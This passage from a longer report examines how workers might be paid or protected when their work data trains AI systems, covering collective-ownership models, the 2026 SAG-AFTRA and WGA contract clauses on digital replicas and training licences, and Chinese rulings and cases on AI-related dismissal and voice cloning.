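The ban that participants read about was narrower than the one in the model. It would have stopped companies from training on the by-products of everyday work, but they could still have hired people to produce training data. Such a rule would leave Mercor's business intact and could even increase it. People would know when they were teaching a system and could set a price for that work, which Kathryn Sullivan and Meta's employees couldn't do.

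### What collective ownership assumes

Collective ownership gives workers the best result in the table, and both sides do better than under a ban. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that one union represents all the workers, that it cares only about their total income, and that they don't fall out over how to divide the money. The workers also have no reason to hold back as long as nobody's pay falls when she contributes more, for instance because they all receive equal shares.

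Equal shares would be hard to maintain in a real workplace. Cullen and colleagues expect conflict between skilled and less skilled workers, since the best performers' data can be worth far more. A top agent might leave the union and sell her recordings herself, which would bring back the competition the union was supposed to prevent. Equal shares also give her little reason to explain what she knows if that takes effort. In the model, only concealment takes effort, but writing a good guide to one's job can take weeks.

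Another assumption is that the company loses the data when talks fail. But a company can delete a recording and keep a model that has already learned from it, as Ekelhart and colleagues show by tracing the path from log to successor. A union would also need the right to stop the company from using the trained model, and even that wouldn't help if the company could buy a similar system from someone else.

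Finally, a company has to accept collective ownership or be required to by law. In the example, the company earns 17 per worker if it owns the data and the agents share. Even if they all conceal as much as they can, it earns slightly more than it would under collective ownership. Cullen and colleagues show that companies sometimes prefer collective ownership, but only if concealment would cost them enough. Employers who haven't noticed any withholding therefore have little reason to offer it.

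### What actors and writers have won

Hollywood's unions have negotiated some of the most detailed AI clauses so far. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won its first AI protections, including rules on informed consent and pay, after a 118-day strike in 2023. Its members approved a new four-year film and television contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42% in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

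The strongest clauses concern digital replicas, computer-made copies of a particular performer. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes. Producers already needed consent to use a replica that someone else had made, but could negotiate any price. They now have to pay at least the daily rate for a live performer, plus residuals (further payments when a production is shown again) wherever a live performer would have earned them. From July 2027, new productions will also need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* adds that producers need an "articulable business reason" to scan someone.

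Two clauses deal with weaknesses in the ownership models. During a strike, producers may not use a replica when they need the performer's consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio could keep filming with copies of the people on the picket line. Cullen and colleagues' collective result depends on the same condition, that the company can't use the workers' data if talks fail. The second clause keeps a producer responsible for the rules after it transfers a replica, unless the union approves the new owner and that owner accepts the rules in writing. A support agent has no such protection when her company builds a successor model.

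Actors have much weaker rights over training. If a studio sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial AI system on performances, it has to notify the union in writing and, if asked, discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The clause covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for systems open to the public, so a studio that trained its own internal system wouldn't have to give notice under it.

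Writers got similar terms. The Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* describes a duty to give written notice of training licences and a right to request a discussion about them. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that the guild asked for payment and the studios refused. The guild still reserves the right to argue that training on its members' scripts is prohibited, according to its *Know Your Rights*.

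Actors also won some protection against replacement by synthetic characters that aren't copies of a specific person. Producers say they don't intend to use these "synthetics" in human roles unless the synthetics bring "significant additional value". If a producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages, which could exceed what a human performer would have earned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. In Gans and Landry's terms, such a clause makes a trained system less likely to end the job, which weakens workers' reason to obstruct its training.

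There is no evidence on whether any of these terms improve cooperation, and film would be a poor place to look for it. An actor who gave a bad performance to spoil the training data would also spoil the film and damage her career. The contracts share out the money earned from material that people already have every reason to make well. A support agent or lawyer can leave knowledge out of the record without doing the job any worse, so she may respond more strongly to the terms on offer.

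No union agreement from 2026 appears to pay staff a set price for data from their ordinary work. Data companies do pay people to produce training data, usually by the hour or the task. Unlike a completion bonus, this arrangement pays contractors more the longer the training lasts and nothing extra when the system works.

### Dismissal and proof in China

Law can protect workers where contracts don't. Caixin reports Chinese rulings that an AI upgrade doesn't automatically justify changing a worker's job terms. A worker who can rely on these rulings risks less by completing the AI's training, much as she would if the company had made a redeployment promise that a court would enforce. The rulings still allow dismissals on other grounds or by agreement, and nobody has measured whether they make employees more willing to document their work.

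They also don't settle who may use a worker's knowledge or personality. Li Yao, a former video editor, discovered after resigning that her old company was using an AI clone of her voice in advertisements without her consent. She spends her evenings finding and reporting the ads, but new videos soon replace the ones the company deletes. She has some arguments under Chinese law. An AI-generated voice or style that people can recognise as hers may infringe her personality rights, and employers may process personal data only as needed to manage staff. But court cases are slow and expensive, and the people who win them are mostly celebrities.

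People can recognise a voice, but according to Caixin, it is extremely difficult to prove that a company used a specific employee's data to train a model. This would also make a completion bonus or an individual ownership right hard to enforce. Some Chinese experts propose "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value that companies get from their skills, based on a record of each time a person and a machine work together. The record would give workers the evidence they need to claim payment, but they would have to accept even more recording of how they do their jobs.
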